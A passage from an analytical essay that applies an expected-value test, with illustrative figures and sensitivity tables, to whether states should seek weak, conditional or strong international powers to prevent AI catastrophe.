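If the attempt succeeds, the powers prevent an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L* and cost *C*, so the net gain is *prL* − *C*. That happens with probability *f*. With probability 1 − *f* the attempt fails and costs *b*. The attempt is therefore worthwhile when:

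*f*(*prL* − *C*) > (1 − *f*)*b*

These numbers are purely illustrative. *L* is 100, so one unit is 1 per cent of the catastrophe, while *p* is 0.05, *r* is 0.3, *C* is 1 and *b* is 0.1. The value of *C* could stand for a 1 per cent chance that someone permanently abuses the powers and causes a loss as great as the catastrophe. The value of *b* would fit a case in which the failed attempt makes a later treaty, worth 2 units, 5 percentage points less likely.

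The powers would then prevent an expected loss of 1.5 (0.05 × 0.3 × 100), for a net gain of 0.5. If the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 0.05 and the expected harm from failure is 0.09, so it is not worth making. At 20 per cent, the gain is 0.10 and the harm is 0.08, so it is. The break-even chance is:

*f* = *b* / (*prL* − *C* + *b*) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17

An attempt that will probably fail can therefore still be worth making. If the first failure made later success more likely, *b* would be negative, and the attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success as long as *prL* was greater than *C*. The defeat of California's SB 1047 may have helped in this way, since its sponsor got a milder law passed the following year.

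### Where the positions part

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Net gain if the attempt succeeds | Break-even *f* | Who might argue for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 17% | – |
| *p* rises to 0.10 | 2.0 | 5% | MIRI, which expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems too capable to survive |
| *p* falls to 0.02 | −0.4 | None | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to learn from small failures |
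| *r* falls to 0.15 | −0.25 | None | Critics who expect rules to go out of date |
| *C* rises to 2 | −0.5 | None | People who fear a captured agency |
| *C* falls to 0.5 | 1.0 | 9% | People who trust safeguards such as appeals and sunset clauses |
| *b* rises to 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | Leicht, who thinks campaigns for treaties can backfire |
| *b* falls to 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% | People who think asking costs little |

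Critics who doubt that a treaty is feasible disagree with its supporters about *f* and *b*, and could change their minds if they became more hopeful about the politics. Critics who think the powers would do more harm than good believe that *prL* is smaller than *C*, so no chance of success would be high enough to persuade them, and they would worry more if a treaty became more likely.

The result is very sensitive to *p*. A value of 0.05 is half of Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI over the next century, which amounts to assuming that half of such catastrophes would come without a usable warning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if development goes at full speed. A rule that makes a developer do more safety research before advancing cuts the chance to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent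 of the value of five years of AI services. If the risk fell that much, the attempt would be worthwhile at any *f* above about 0.2 per cent, even if *C* were 13.

But the 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it includes catastrophes that follow a warning. Gan also shows why *r* is hard to estimate. Slowing AI down reduces the risk only if researchers use the time to make it safer, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. To keep monthly risk under a ceiling without delaying development by more than a year, the research would have to be at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

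The definition of *p* favours waiting, because it assumes that governments would prevent every catastrophe that follows a usable warning. In the earlier illustrative figures for warning shots, a timely warning had only a 12.6 per cent chance of producing adequate powers. Suppose there is another 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that follows a warning. Governments would fail to create those powers in about 87 per cent of such cases, which would raise the relevant risk from 5 to about 9.4 per cent and lower the break-even chance to about 5 per cent.

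### Waiting in order to learn

The test compares trying now with not trying, but advocates could also wait until they know more. Suppose *f* is 0.2 and *p* is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero. Trying now is worth 0.02. If advocates could learn the true value of *p* within a year, they would try only in the dangerous case, where the attempt is worth 0.32. Waiting would therefore be worth 0.16 on average, eight times as much as trying now.

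That calculation assumes that none of the danger falls within the year. If a quarter of it did, waiting would be worth about 0.085, which is still better than trying at once. If half of it did, waiting would be worth only 0.01, and trying at once would be better. So the disagreement about timing is partly about whether knowledge improves faster than the danger approaches.

Waiting alone may not teach people much. Bostrom published his argument about existential risk in 2002, and experts still disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. They would probably learn more from compulsory incident reports or from inspectors with access to frontier models. Koh and Sanguanmoo recognise that people also learn about AI by scaling it up. A complete halt would therefore slow some of the learning that was meant to justify it.

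### What the test leaves out

Nobody can calculate *p* from past frequencies, and reasonable people might put it anywhere from 0.001 to 0.2. With the other inputs unchanged, the powers would prevent an expected loss of between 0.03 and 6, at a cost of 1. People who disagree this much can't settle the matter with the test, but they can use it to find out which of their disagreements would change the decision.

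The calculation also omits the benefits of AI unless *C* includes them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* discusses opponents of precaution, such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argue that these benefits are certain and the existential risk is speculative. A five-year halt that delayed benefits worth 0.2 units a year would raise *C* from 1 to 2, and the attempt would no longer be worthwhile at any *f*. Most of the benefits might arrive eventually, but a patient who died during the delay would not get them. An agency that only inspected data centres would cause much less delay.

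The inputs also affect one another. Negotiators might raise *f* from 0.1 to 0.2 by exempting military projects, but if that reduced *r* from 0.3 to 0.2, the powers would prevent a loss of 1 at a cost of 1. Success would then bring no net gain, and failure would still do harm, so the value of the attempt would fall from −0.04 to −0.08 even though its chance of success had doubled.

Finally, *f* depends partly on what advocates do. Pessimism about a treaty can be self-fulfilling, and research can make a treaty more practical. If engineers found a way to check data centres and the American and Chinese governments both trusted it, *f* might rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and an attempt that would be a mistake today would become worthwhile. So a low *f* is a better argument against launching a campaign now than against doing the research that might raise it.

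### Tiny chances of vast losses

A loss can be so large that it dominates the calculation even when it is very unlikely. Someone who counts every future generation might set *L* at 100 million instead of 100. Even with *p* at one in ten million, the powers would prevent an expected loss of 3, more than their cost of 1.

Economic models can give similar results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who wants to maximise human welfare and faces a risk of extinction that seems almost negligible. The planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove that risk, especially if AI would otherwise make the economy grow quickly and the planner valued the future nearly as much as the present.

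Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an astronomical reward in another world if you hand over your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the stranger keeps increasing the reward, its expected value will eventually exceed that of your money. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory of choice has at least one of three uncomfortable implications: it sometimes requires giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a greater one, it sometimes requires refusing enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

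Ignoring any chance of catastrophe below a fixed threshold, such as one in 1,000, would let small risks add up. If each of 100 training runs had a one in 2,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, a regulator using this rule would approve them all, and the combined risk would be about 5 per cent.

The problem is less serious for AI powers than it looks, because the powers could cause a vast loss as well as prevent one. If there were also a one in ten million chance that the agency led to an equally terrible permanent dictatorship, *C* would be at least 10, more than the 3 the powers were worth. When the two losses are the same size and the other costs are small by comparison, *L* cancels out, and the powers are worth having if they remove more risk than they add. In the original example, they remove 1.5 percentage points and add 1.

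Most prominent supporters of early powers do not rely on tiny chances either. Ord's estimate was one in ten, and a government would not ignore a 10 per cent chance of losing a major war. The objection is stronger against someone who accepts that *p* is tiny and still wants a worldwide halt.

### Weak, conditional and strong powers

States can also choose how much power to give an agency. Weaker powers are easier to obtain and less dangerous if abused, but they are less likely to prevent a catastrophe. The table gives illustrative inputs for each kind of power and the value of attempting it at different levels of risk, with *L* still at 100.

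| Powers | *f* | *r* | *C* | *b* | Value if *p* = 0.02 | Value if *p* = 0.05 | Value if *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: shared standards and incident reports | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Conditional: inspection now, a halt after a trigger | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Strong: inspection, licensing and halts from the start | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.11 |

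On these numbers, weak powers are the best choice at low and moderate risk, and conditional powers are best at high risk. Strong powers rank last at every level of risk, mainly because they are so unlikely to be agreed. If all three were certain to be agreed, strong powers would be worth the most at *p* = 0.10 (2.0, against 1.5 for conditional powers and 0.45 for weak ones).

The value of conditional powers depends on the trigger working. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, notes that a staged decision counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a real choice about whether to use the right. The UN forces promised in Article 43 failed the first condition because states never agreed on the troops. If an AI trigger failed half the time, *r* would fall to 0.1 and the value of conditional powers at *p* =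 0.10 would drop from 0.34 to 0.09, below both alternatives.

States could also begin with weak powers and add to them, as they did with nuclear inspection. Incident reports would help them learn how dangerous AI is, and a working agency would already have staff and procedures when they wanted it to do more. At *p* = 0.05, a weak agreement would be worth 0.20 once states had signed it. If it also raised the chance of later agreeing on conditional powers from 25 to 35 per cent, its value would rise by about 0.055, or roughly a quarter. But leaders who had signed a weak agreement might feel they had dealt with the problem, which would reduce the chance of a stronger one.
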